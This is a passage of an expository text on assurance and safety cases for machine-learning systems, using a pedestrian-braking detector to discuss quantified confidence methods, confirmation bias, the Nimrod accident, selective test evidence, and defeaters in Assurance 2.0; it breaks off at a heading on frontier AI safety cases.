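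Simulated miles can raise confidence only up to a limit. Suppose one dangerous detector in five is dangerous only because of something the simulator leaves out, such as how pale cloth looks against snow. Those detectors pass however far they drive in simulation, so P(E | not C) never falls below 0.2 and the likelihood ratio never exceeds five to one. An assessor who starts at even odds could not get beyond 83% confidence with any number of simulated miles. Road tests have a similar limit, which depends on how often faulty labels or an unrepresentative sample would hide the danger.

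A measured failure rate is the share of tested inputs on which the system breaks a requirement. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Simon Burton calls it a proxy for the failure rate in use, because the measured rate is calculated as if all inputs were equally likely.

Burton follows the chain of events that leads to an accident. A gap in the training data leaves a weakness in the network, some input triggers the weakness, and the network gives a wrong answer. The answer becomes dangerous only if later processing fails to correct it. Test results at the end of this chain are rarely enough to justify the claim, so Burton also wants evidence about the network's specific weaknesses and about how well later processing catches errors.

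A network is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the objects it reports with a score of 0.8 are really there. Evidence of good calibration supports the braking claim if the controller uses the scores to decide when to slow down. If the controller ignores them, good calibration doesn't help the car brake for a pedestrian the network has missed.

Accuracy, robustness and calibration scores may come from the same labelled images, so an assessor who treats the scores as independent and adds up their weights would overstate the support for the claim.

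### A separate argument for confidence

In 2011 Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly, John Knight and Patrick Graydon proposed separating the safety argument, which links claims to evidence, from a confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust the evidence, the context and each inference. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) describes their approach.

The safety argument and the confidence argument connect at assurance claim points, which engineers mark on the safety argument's diagram. A point can sit on an inference (an arrow between claims), a piece of context or a solution (the GSN term for a reference to evidence). At each point, the confidence argument has to show that the marked item is trustworthy and suitable for its purpose.

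A short confidence argument for the braking test would need at least three points.

| Marked item | What the argument has to show | Possible evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution: the report of 30,000 encounters with no misses | The labels are right, the company tested the version it will release, and it left out no failed test | A separate team relabels a random sample from laser-scanner recordings, and an auditor checks the test logs | Both teams may overlook the same people |
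| Context: the operational domain | The tests cover the places and seasons in which the company will sell the car | A comparison of the test sites with the sales plan | Owners may drive elsewhere |
| Inference: from no misses to a limit of one in 10,000 | The encounters are independent and have the frequencies of real use | A random sample of journeys, with no more than one encounter from each | The frequencies may change after release |

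Suppose the assessor gives each of the three a 95% probability. The test result supports the claim in the intended way only if all three hold. If they are independent, the probability of that is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 86%. If nobody knows how they are related, the safe figure is 85%, because the three 5% doubts could add up to 15%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires a further claim that justifies the method of calculation. It also accepts that many assessors will do no calculation and simply judge whether the remaining doubts matter.

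Separating the arguments makes it easier to see which doubts the company has answered. But confidence arguments can become complex, as *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* warns.

 

SMIRK, the simulated braking system, has 34 items of evidence, so it would need at least 34 points, plus any marked on inferences or context. Each confidence argument also rests on its own evidence, such as the relabelling, which someone could question in turn. At some level the assessor has to stop and make a judgement. The 2015 paper suggests using numerical estimates to cope with this complexity, but acknowledges that they are controversial.

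### Calculating confidence

Many of the proposed calculations use Bayesian networks. These are diagrams in which each node stands for an uncertain statement, such as "the labels are right", and arrows show which statements bear directly on which others. The assessor supplies probabilities, and software calculates the probability of the top claim. Unlike an ordinary tree, a Bayesian network can represent one labelling team's influence on several test results.

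Hobbs and colleagues give an example with two pieces of evidence that an algorithm is correct. They are 90% sure that the test results are right, but give them a strength of only 17%, because no finite set of tests covers every case. They give a formal proof full strength but are only 50% sure that it is right, because no expert has checked it. Their formula treats the two items as independent support for the claim and gives a confidence of 1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.5 × 1), or about 58%. Complete certainty about the test results would raise this only to 58.5%, while 90% confidence in the proof would raise it to about 92%. The engineers should therefore have the proof checked before running more tests.

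Other methods use belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. In ordinary probability, an assessor who gives a claim 0.6 must give its negation 0.4. With a belief function, the assessor can put 0.6 on the claim and 0.1 on its negation, and leave 0.3 uncommitted to show that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. This is useful for a network whose workings nobody understands well.

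The usual rule for combining belief functions assumes independent sources. If two reports each assign 0.6 belief to the claim and leave 0.4 uncommitted, the combined belief is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84. Ten such reports give a combined belief of 0.9999. If all ten describe the same labelled images, the assessor has become almost certain by counting the same evidence ten times.

### Counterexamples to the calculations

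Graydon and Holloway (2016; journal version 2017), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, tested twelve such methods at NASA. They reproduced the proposers' own examples where they could, then made small changes to see whether the results still made sense. They kept the original structures and weights, which made it harder for a proposer to reply that they had misused the method. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. Two of the others had no example they could reproduce, and the third had an example unsuitable for the exercise.

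In some of the counterexamples, missing or contrary evidence has too little effect on the calculated confidence. One of the arguments examined covers 21 hazards. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the engineers have controlled 20 of them and knows that they have not controlled the last. A simple average still gives 94% confidence overall. Two of the methods use weighted averages. One of them calculates confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in the proof that it meets the specification. With equal weights, a perfect proof that a computation meets a worthless specification would get a middling score.

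Other counterexamples depend on how engineers choose to divide up hazards. Suppose a car has two hazards, one controlled with 50% confidence and the other with 99%. The average is about 75%. If the engineers split the second hazard into nine smaller ones, each with 99% confidence, the average rises to 94%, although the car is no safer. Some counterexamples apply only to a particular method.

The evidence in favour of the methods was also thin. One team had 31 master's students judge example arguments and found that its method's results differed from the students' judgements by about as much as the students' own judgements differed between two attempts. But the team had used the same students' answers to set the method's parameters. Another team gave a presentation to 21 safety experts and asked whether its method would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral,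 but Graydon and Holloway point out that people in such surveys may give the answers they think the researchers want.

Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should recommend these methods for deciding whether to put a critical system into service until researchers have validated them further. They accept that a method that fails on a counterexample could still do better on average than unaided judgement, but its proposers would have to demonstrate this with controlled experiments or historical studies.

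### Replies to the critique

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, accept the counterexamples and trace them to particular faults. Rules for combining belief functions can give unrealistic results when there are many beliefs to combine. Bayesian networks include the probability that a claim is true when one of its premises is false, which experts can rarely estimate. If an assessor sets this probability at 70%, the network still gives the claim a 70% probability when the premise is known to be false.

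Nešić and colleagues count only the cases in which every premise is true, which gives a lower limit on belief in the claim. If one hazard is known to be uncontrolled, that limit is zero. They retested their method on Graydon and Holloway's cases and report that it behaved as expected.

Under such a cautious rule, confidence in the whole argument can be much lower than confidence in each part. If an argument needs all 21 hazards to be under control, and the assessor is 99% sure of each independently, confidence in the whole is only 81%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which used an argument of this form, conjectures that assessors would find it very hard to reach the confidence required at the bottom of the argument.

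 The same study suggests that several diverse arguments for one claim might ease the problem.

Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended a product rule themselves, but have largely dropped it because it made confidence in the top claim very low in every case and hardly reflected the structure of the argument. They now choose a formula according to how the claims relate. They multiply doubts when independent sources support the same claim, and take a weighted average when claims cover separate hazards. They keep the product rule for arguments in which every step has to succeed.

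They say that this method escapes Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, mainly because assessors first check whether the argument is logically sound and calculate confidence only if it passes. A case with a known, uncontrolled hazard would fail that check. But the formula for separate hazards is an average, so an assessor who wrongly accepted the last of the 21 claims could still arrive at 94%.

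The new method also handles doubts about independence poorly. In the example with 95% confidence from testing and 90% from code analysis, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose the assessor is only 90% sure that the two are adequately diverse and independent. They multiply the combined 99.5% by 90% to get 89.5%, which is less than testing alone gave. If independence were the only doubt, their own rule for overlapping evidence would give at least 95%. The rule for combining sources also assumes that favourable evidence only removes concerns, so it cannot reproduce Littlewood and Wright's result, in which a clean test creates a new concern about the oracle.

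Bloomfield and Rushby defend numbers partly on the grounds that people can interpret words differently. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials read "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. They concede that numbers misled managers before the Challenger disaster. Engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on risk estimates that understated the danger. Hobbs and colleagues offer a more modest defence. They treat the figures as starting points and look only at how much confidence in the top claim changes when they vary one input. This is enough to show that a case depends heavily on one approver, even if nobody believes the overall figure.

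Practitioners seem to share some of the critics' doubts. In 2024, researchers interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The participants most often gained confidence through peer review, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist. They preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. They said that formal methods for assessing confidence took extra work, came with too little guidance and gave subjective results that were hard to trust. Interviews can't establish whether peer review catches more errors than a calculation would. That would take the kind of controlled experiment that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

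## Whether writing a safety argument invites confirmation bias

The fifth supporting claim in the braking example is that authors and reviewers looked hard for reasons to doubt the safety case. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that trying to show that a system is safe discourages them from looking. She argues in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that people can always make a case that a system is safe, whether it is or not. Because of confirmation bias, they tend to look for evidence for the conclusion they are working towards and to interpret what they find as supporting it. Engineers who set out to prove a system safe will therefore concentrate on evidence that it is. She concludes that regulators should not certify systems on the basis of safety arguments.

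Engineers doing hazard analysis look for ways a system could cause harm, rather than reasons to believe it is safe. In STPA, the method Leveson developed, they model how a system's controllers act on its other parts, work out what the system must never do, and look for situations in which it would do so. She reports that one analysis of a missile defence system found so many ways it could launch by accident that testing and deployment were delayed by six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended.

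In a braking system designed like SMIRK, the network examines only objects that the radar has already detected. An engineer gathering evidence that the network rarely misses people might never think of a person whom the radar overlooks, but would soon do so if they asked how the car could fail to brake.

In *NYTimes*, a mailing-list discussion named after a newspaper article, Leveson (2014) wrote that some US companies favoured safety cases because they hoped to avoid the rigorous hazard analysis that existing rules require. Tracy White, who works with a regulator that relies on safety cases, objected that a safety case would normally include a claim that the company had done such an analysis. They disagree partly about whether companies write a safety case in addition to the analysis or instead of it.

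### Late arguments and paperwork

Critics often combine Leveson's objection with two others, which *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) treats separately. One is to after-the-fact assurance, in which engineers write the case once the design is finished, too late for what they learn to change the system. The other is to the paperwork exercise, in which they aim only to produce a document. MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate safety arguments but do little to make the system safe.

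Neither problem requires bias. The detector's developers could write a thorough case a month before launch, discover that the detector misses people in pale coats, and have no time to retrain it. They could also write a good case early, and the people who run the cars might never read it. Biased engineers could start early and consult their case every week. The problems can still reinforce each other, and Hawkins points out that writing the case late increases the pressure to show that the system is safe.

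### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The Nimrod had a safety case, which became a main subject of the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave.

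Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the Nimrod's manufacturer took four years to write the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody at the aircraft's home base helped write it, and few there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

The safety case listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces part of the review's summary, identifies it as H73, a fire in the duct that held the hot pipe. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had not properly assessed H73 and had left it "Open" and "Unclassified". It left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified.

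Much of this fits Leveson's objection. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the aircraft's past success and a widespread assumption that it was safe turned the work into an exercise in documentation instead of analysis. Haddon-Cave criticises military safety cases in general for arguing that equipment is safe without examining why it might not be. He also warns that a GSN chart can become self-fulfilling, because its top goal is to show that the system is safe.

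But Nimrod is weaker evidence than Leveson suggests. She says in her slides that the investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave lists seven factors, including poor design, earlier fuel leaks that raised no alarm, heavier use of an ageing aircraft and budget cuts. He also concludes, in a passage that Hawkins quotes, that XV230 would not have been lost if the authors had prepared the safety case with proper skill and care.

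The safety case also came late, after the type had been flying for about 30 years, and the people preparing it treated it largely as paperwork. Rushed work alone could have left H73 open, so we cannot tell from the accident how much harm confirmation bias did. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable". He recommended renaming them "risk cases", writing them in-house and giving the people who fly and maintain the equipment a major role.

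### Hobbs's experiment and other direct evidence

In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reported an experiment on whether the notation used to write a safety argument influences the argument's structure. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, later described it as "some evidence" that using GSN leads to confirmation bias. But an argument's structure is only an indirect sign of harm, because someone could write a one-sided argument and still know about every hazard. To show that a notation makes systems less safe, an experiment would also have to count the hazards each group missed.

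BlackBerry QNX, where Hobbs worked on assurance cases, wrote six of them for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, each in GSN and again as a Bayesian network. All six satisfied the auditors. In 2018 the company kept GSN but told engineers to record every doubt they had about the system's safety, and they found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed.

One of these problems involved an automatic code check. Programmers had to publish its results whenever they submitted a change for review. In earlier years, they had said that they followed this rule, and a spot check supported this. When the company instead asked whether they could recall any time someone had not followed it, some remembered that revised versions of a change sometimes went out without new results. These programmers had been uneasy about this for some time but had not thought it serious enough to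 report.

QNX changed the question but kept GSN, which suggests that the notation did not cause the earlier misses. The Bayesian networks had missed the same problems. The result supports Leveson's broader point that people find more faults when they look for them. However, QNX had no comparison group, and its engineers had already assessed the product six times. Hobbs adds that ordinary audits could have found the problems he describes, although they did not.

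*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts. Some worried that the flexible format of assurance cases lets manufacturers leave out awkward matters, through bias or conflict of interest. But three thought that writing the case made developers think more rigorously, and one of them described noticing assumptions and then asking whether there was any evidence for them. The opinions of nine people do not show which effect is larger.

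### What learned components add

Developers of learned components have many opportunities to select favourable evidence, because a single test can produce hundreds of figures and they can easily train another version. Suppose a company tests its pedestrian detector on 1,500 encounters in each of 20 cities and plans to launch in the city with the best result. If the detector misses one person in 400 in every city, the chance that it misses no one in a particular city's test is (1 − 1/400)^1,500, or about 2.3%. The chance that this happens in at least one of the 20 cities is 1 − (1 − 0.0234)^20, or about 38%.

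If one does, the company can truthfully report 1,500 encounters there without a miss. By the rule of three, that would support an upper limit of one miss in 500 encounters, which is false.

The company was honest, and launching in the city with the best result was sensible, but it was a mistake to use the same result both to choose the city and to measure the detector. The 20 results together would contain about 75 misses on average, enough to show a reader that the detector was poor. Even a reader who knew only the number of cities could correct for the selection. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among 20 cities raises the multiplier in the rule of three from 3 to about 6. The result with no misses then supports only the claim that the detector misses at most one encounter in 250, which is true. The company could also run another 1,500 encounters in the chosen city. This detector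 would have only a 2.3% chance of completing them without a miss.

Developers can also lower the threshold score at which the detector reports a person until the test shows no misses. The evidence can still be valid if they decide in advance to set the threshold at the lowest score that any of 30,000 people receives. The true miss rate can then exceed one in 10,000 only if none of those people is among the lowest-scoring ten-thousandth of pedestrians. That has about a 5% chance of happening, so the usual 95% limit still holds.

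A lower threshold also causes more ghost braking. If the developers try several networks and thresholds and keep whichever combination looks best on both measures, the simple calculation no longer applies.

Repeated use of one test set is harder to correct for. Suppose a separate team keeps the 30,000 encounters secret and tells the developers only whether each new version beat the previous best. After 20 answers, the developers could have arrived at any of 2^20, or about a million, different versions. For a final test with no misses to guarantee the limit whichever version they reached, it would need about 169,000 encounters, because the usual multiplier of 3 rises to ln(2^20/0.05), or about 16.9. This is the worst case, because a change that helps on the test set will often help on the road too. Developers who can look at the individual misses learn much more from each test, so in the worst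 case they would need an even larger final test.

The company usually controls the labels as well. Suppose a test records six misses in 30,000 encounters. The engineers examine all six, decide that a van completely hid the person in three of them, and remove those three from the count. The measured miss rate falls from one in 5,000 to one in 10,000. Each removal may be correct, but nobody searched the rest of the footage as carefully for people whom both the labellers and the detector overlooked.

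### Replies from defenders of safety cases

Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil and gas platforms for HSE after Piper Alpha, accepts in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that confirmation bias matters, and says this is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on challenging the cases they receive. He also cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases improve how companies identify and control hazards. For some companies, writing a safety case was the first time they had thought about their operations so systematically. Vectra reviewed perceived benefits, so its findings have some of the same limits as the interviews.

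Habli, Alexander and Hawkins concede more in *Safety Cases*, although all three work on safety cases at the University of York. They accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible and the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. They reject the objection that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, pointing out that early researchers at York and Adelard wanted the case to develop along with the system. That is a good answer to the claim that safety cases have to be written late, although some, such as Nimrod's, were.

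They add that researchers have not established whether most safety activities work, because the effects are very hard to measure, so the useful question is whether safety cases do better than the alternatives. This is a fair reply to anyone who would replace safety cases with another method whose effect on accidents nobody has measured. It does not show that safety cases are worth their cost, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge that the money for them probably comes from other safety work.

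Habli and colleagues sketch a study that would compare three ways of assuring aircraft software: a GSN safety case, a detailed log of hazards, and the documents that the existing aviation software standard requires. The measure would be the number of safety incidents caused by software over five years of operation. They suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for conventional wheel-braking software but reduce incidents for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. If so, arguments would help most with novel systems, such as learned detectors, whose developers also have the most freedom to select evidence. Habli and colleagues are unsure that industry would pay for such an expensive study.

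Hawkins's 2025 method changes how engineers work but keeps the same notation. They draft one level of the argument, list the significant challenges to it, decide how to answer each one, and make the necessary changes before drafting the next level. They might rebut a challenge, change the design, give reasons to trust a document, or require checks once the system is in use. People outside the team review the case, and the engineers update it throughout the system's life.

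His example is an insulin pump. The first draft covers three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. When the engineers ask whether the list is complete, they find a report of allergic reactions to the pump's materials and add a fourth hazard. Developers of the braking system who asked the same question might notice, while there was still time to collect more images, that they had none of people in pale coats.

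The method addresses the problem of safety arguments written late, because the challenges arise during design. It also gives the safety case a practical use, because parts of the case set out what the system's operators have to do. Bias is harder to remove, because the developers raise the first challenges to their own argument. Hawkins advises them to concentrate on significant challenges rather than list many trivial ones, but a team convinced that its detector works might consider pale coats a trivial challenge, and would then depend on outside reviewers to disagree. Hawkins has so far illustrated the method only on the simplified pump, and leaves trials on more complex systems and by independent developers to future work.

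### Whether checklists avoid the bias

Leveson argues that a company following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because it does not choose what to show the regulator. Les Chambers, who wrote the safety case for part of an underground railway, disagreed with her on the mailing list. He thinks any regime in which developers supply the evidence is vulnerable, because they can choose which true facts to present. He also observed that companies can produce beautiful records of a review that achieved little. The code check at BlackBerry QNX supports his view, since the engineers were asked only whether they had followed a required process, and their reassuring answer was partly wrong.

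Other engineers on the System Safety Mailing List doubted that safety cases make the bias worse. In the list's *NYTimes* (2014) discussion, Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs did not suffer badly from it. A participant in the *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* discussion knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and saw no systematic bias in how assessors approached it. These are the impressions of experienced people, who would find it hard to notice a bias that everyone in their industry shared.

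Evidence from accident rates is also inconclusive. Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), as quoted by Wilkinson, states that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source. Leveson also warned against crediting safety cases with Britain's good workplace safety record, which she said predated them by at least a century.

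Checklists have an advantage when the danger is selective reporting. A rule could require the company to report results from all 20 cities, decide in advance which encounters to exclude, and use test data held by someone else. The company could not then present the one city with clean results as though it had chosen that city beforehand. The company could make the same commitments in a safety case, but it would have to volunteer them.

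On the other hand, a checklist covers only the hazards its writers thought of. If it does not mention snow, a detector that misses people in pale coats against it can pass every item. Wilkinson notes that prescriptive rules also imply that anyone who follows them will be safe, which is as hard to prove as the claim in a safety case. Checks on whether a company followed its own procedures can become paperwork too. Haddon-Cave recalls a witness at the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash who complained that auditors chased paper trails without checking what was happening on the ground.

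Leveson's best example of prescription is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an excellent record and does not use safety cases. Wilkinson replies that detailed rules suit a single operator with a few similar classes of submarine, while offshore platforms differ widely in design and belong to many companies. Pedestrian detectors are more like the platforms, because each company has its own network and training data and changes them often. But regulators could write detailed rules for testing detectors without prescribing how to build them.

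Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, recommended combining fixed rules with safety cases, and Britain adopted both. For the braking detector, a regulator could choose the test conditions and hold the data, while the company's argument covered hazards the rules omit. Someone would still have to judge that argument, and Leveson doubts the US government would provide enough qualified regulators to do it.

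## Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Some safety engineers want every safety case to include a search for doubts like BlackBerry QNX's. They record each reason to doubt a claim, inference or piece of evidence as a defeater, and the case is not finished until every defeater has been dealt with.

The most detailed method of this kind is Assurance 2.0. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed it partly to guard against confirmation bias and partly because they had seen ordinary safety cases flounder when engineers applied them to autonomous systems that rely on machine learning. If the method works, it would back the fifth supporting claim in the braking example, that authors and reviewers looked hard for defeaters and dealt with them.

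### Ways to attack an argument

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) explain the types of defeater with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, such as the discovery that Tweety is a penguin. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, such as the possibility that Tweety is really a bat. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the step from the evidence to the conclusion, since Tweety may belong to a species that flies but be too young to do so.

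In the braking example, a second test in which the detector missed 20 people in 30,000 encounters would be a rebutting defeater, since a detector exactly at its limit would miss about three. A discovery that the labellers had overlooked people in pale coats would be an undermining defeater. If the company had run all its tests in summer, that would be an undercutting defeater, because the results could be accurate and still be weak evidence about performance in winter. Bloomfield and Rushby use only two categories and count doubts about the quality of evidence as undercutting.

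### Eliminative argumentation

Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. Goodenough and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, applied this idea to safety cases. In their view, a successful test raises confidence only if engineers can name a doubt that it removes.

Their example is the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous, and the evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguities and a log that shows no user errors. The experts might have reviewed an old design or done the review badly. The log might be inaccurate, or the trials too few. The people in the trials, or the conditions in which they used the keypad, might have been untypical. Goodenough and colleagues treat the first four of these doubts as eliminated and the last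 two as open, and write the result as 4|6 ("four out of six"). The two open doubts concern a version of the distributional assumption, so the method turns up the problem that critics of learned components emphasise.

The score ignores how serious each doubt is. Suppose one company lists ten doubts about its pedestrian detector and resolves all except the possibility that the test labels are wrong, so it scores 9|10. Another company resolves only five of its ten doubts, but the remaining five concern the formatting of its reports. It scores 5|10, although its case is much stronger. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the method does not define how much confidence should rise when engineers resolve a doubt.

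A company could also improve its score by adding doubts that are easy to dismiss. If the first company added ten trivial ones and answered them all, its score would become 19|20. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. It recommends that engineers record how severe each defeater is, why they raised it and, if they dismissed it, why, so that reviewers can check.

Goodenough and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They insist that 4|6 is not a fraction, and they care less about the total than about which doubts remain. An assessor who reads the remaining doubts and ignores the score avoids both problems, but then has to judge how serious each doubt is without help from the method.

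Later versions, called eliminative argumentation, start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it. Engineers have written a case in this form for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. To refute "the detector is unsafe", engineers would have to rule out every way it could be unsafe, so the argument succeeds only if their list is complete.

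### Assurance 2.0 step by step

Assurance 2.0 normally uses an argument to support the positive claim that a system is safe, and defeaters to challenge that argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) set out the method in *Assurance 2.0*, using the testing of a safety system as their running example.

Bloomfield and Rushby want to replace the inductive steps of most safety cases with deductive ones, so that the main claim must be true if the supporting claims are. Suppose a company argues that its test of the detector was sound because the labels and procedure were right and the software it tested is the software it will release. All three claims could be true and the test could still be unsound for another reason. To close the gap, the company adds a side claim that nothing else could make the test unsound, which it must support with something like a hazard analysis. If it cannot do so yet,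 it can insert a placeholder labelled "something missing here" to keep the gap visible.

Engineers can use only five kinds of step in an Assurance 2.0 argument. They can make a vague claim precise, replace a claim with an equivalent one, divide a claim into parts, calculate a value, or connect a claim to evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby think this restriction prevents many reasoning errors, because each kind of step comes with known conditions.

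Engineers accept a piece of evidence only if it distinguishes the claim from its negation, which they can judge informally or with a confirmation measure. Suppose the company checked its method of judging test results against the previous version of the system, and the method did well. If the requirements have changed since then, this seemingly strong evidence doesn't cover the changes, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that it has no value without more information.

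They also separate what a test measured from what the result means. A report that a detector "passed 30,000 encounters" could be true of a bad detector that failed hundreds of others. The rule of three requires that the detector passed 30,000 encounters in a row and that nobody observed any other misses.

Many safety cases explain from scratch why a familiar technique works. Bloomfield and Rushby propose that experts write each explanation once, as a theory that other cases can reuse. A theory of statistical testing would list its conditions, including independent tests and a known operational profile. Each company would then have to show that its own tests meet all of them, and could not leave one out because it was inconvenient.

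Anyone who doubts part of the argument attaches a defeater to it. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe how software then marks each claim in the case as true, false or unsupported. A defeater that nobody has investigated makes the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case. For example, if an engineer attaches "the tests may not represent winter" to the claim that a braking system's tests match road conditions, the software changes the system's top claim from true to unsupported.

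Engineers then investigate the doubt. If they show that it is mistaken, they have refuted the defeater, and the claims above it are supported again. They keep the defeater in the case as a comment for later readers who have the same doubt. If the doubt is right, they have to change the argument and perhaps the system. A successful defeater usually leaves the claim unsupported rather than false, because a flaw in an argument for safety does not prove that the system is dangerous.

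A score of resolved doubts would give 99|100 to a case with 99 refuted defeaters and one open defeater. Under this Assurance 2.0 rule, the case's top claim has the same status as if nobody had refuted any of the defeaters.

A company can also ask a second team to write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. The second team has the easier job, since one strong defeater is enough, and its different viewpoint may produce challenges that the first team would never have considered. However, Bloomfield and Rushby note that a countercase written entirely independently may have such a different structure that many of its objections do not apply to the original argument.

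Engineers may accept a defeater they cannot refute as a residual doubt if they judge the risk to be insignificant, based on its likelihood and impact, and write down why. The software then treats the defeater as if they had refuted it.

**Indefeasibility.** The final test is whether any credible new information would overturn the decision. In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby traces the idea to philosophers explaining why a belief that is true by luck does not count as knowledge. He gives a strict version, that no new information would change the assessor's mind, and a more realistic one, that the assessor cannot imagine any that would. He offers it as a standard for justification, not truth, so an indefeasible case can still be wrong, since certainty about the truth would require omniscience.

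Bloomfield and colleagues use calculated probabilities to decide where more work is needed and to allow cheaper assurance cases for less critical systems, not to accept or reject a completed case.

### Six defeaters for the braking system

The earlier objections to the braking system's safety case can all be written as defeaters. The table gives six and a reasonable response to each.

| Defeater | Objection it comes from | Response | Result |
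|---|---|---|---|
| People in pale coats on snow are more common in real use than in the tests | Test data may not represent real operation | Forbid the system to operate on snow | Narrower claim |
| Roads and pedestrians will change after the tests | Test data may not represent real operation | Monitor the cars in service and start with a small fleet | Residual doubt |
| One miss in 10,000 encounters is too many for a car that drives itself, and tests cannot show a much lower rate | Testing cannot reach strict rates | Use the system only to back up an attentive driver | Narrower claim |
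| Nothing in the network's design gives a reason to expect few faults | Nobody understands the network well enough | Run more tests, so that the case needs less prior confidence | Residual doubt |
| The team that labelled the training images also labelled the tests and may have overlooked the same people | Items of evidence can share a flaw | Have a separate team relabel a random sample using laser-scanner recordings | Refuted, if the sample is clean |
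| The developers chose this version from 20 after seeing how each did on the same tests | Authors select favourable evidence | Test the chosen version on fresh encounters that an outside body holds | Refuted, if it misses nobody |

The last two defeaters are the easiest to deal with because each has a specific cause that someone can check. Without fresh encounters, the company could still narrow its claim to one miss in 5,000, using the same correction as for the 20 cities.

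Narrowing a claim can introduce new defeaters. The car now has to recognise snow, and the driver has to stay attentive while the system is working well, which people find difficult. The company needs a side claim, with evidence, for each of these conditions. Its top claim is now only that the detector misses at most one encounter in 10,000 on roads without snow, as a backup to an attentive driver.

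The doubt about the network's design is harder to remove. Running about 57,000 clean encounters instead of 30,000 would lower the prior confidence an assessor needs from 56% to 10%, but the company would still need to justify the 10%. If the assessor cannot find a justification, the defeater stays open and the top claim is unsupported.

Future changes are the most serious of the six. The winter example has about 250 missed people, which is clearly a significant risk. With a closely monitored fleet of 1,000 cars, only two or three people would be missed, and an assessor might reasonably accept the doubt. But the assessor also has to judge how likely such a change is, and may have no data on changes that have not happened yet.

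Assurance 2.0 therefore records the two deepest objections without answering them, and it does little to answer the others. A company could relabel its images, set aside test data or ban driving in snow without ever attaching a defeater to a diagram. The method mainly helps by preventing the company from showing a supported top claim while any of these doubts is open, and by letting a regulator see which doubts the company chose to accept. Under the same rules, a strict assessor could reject the braking system and a lenient one could accept it, because the method sets no limit on how large a residual doubt may be.

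### Templates for autonomous vehicles

Adelard has already applied the method to learned components. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a sensor based on machine learning, a monitor that supervises the sensor, and later changes to the system. For each of these, they list likely defeaters and ways to answer them.

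Adelard held two workshops to look for more defeaters, with people from Dstl, the ministry, the United States and Germany. It describes the templates as scaffolding and expects engineers to adapt them to their own system. A template could help a company that had never thought about labelling errors shared by its training and test data. If a hurried team treats the lists as complete, it may miss defeaters that aren't on them, as with any checklist.

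The templates show how to organise an argument, but their publication does not establish that any vehicle built with them is safe. The table of defeaters for the braking system was easy to write because it too only organises an argument. Collecting evidence on real roads that refutes those defeaters would be the hard part.

### A frontier AI safety case

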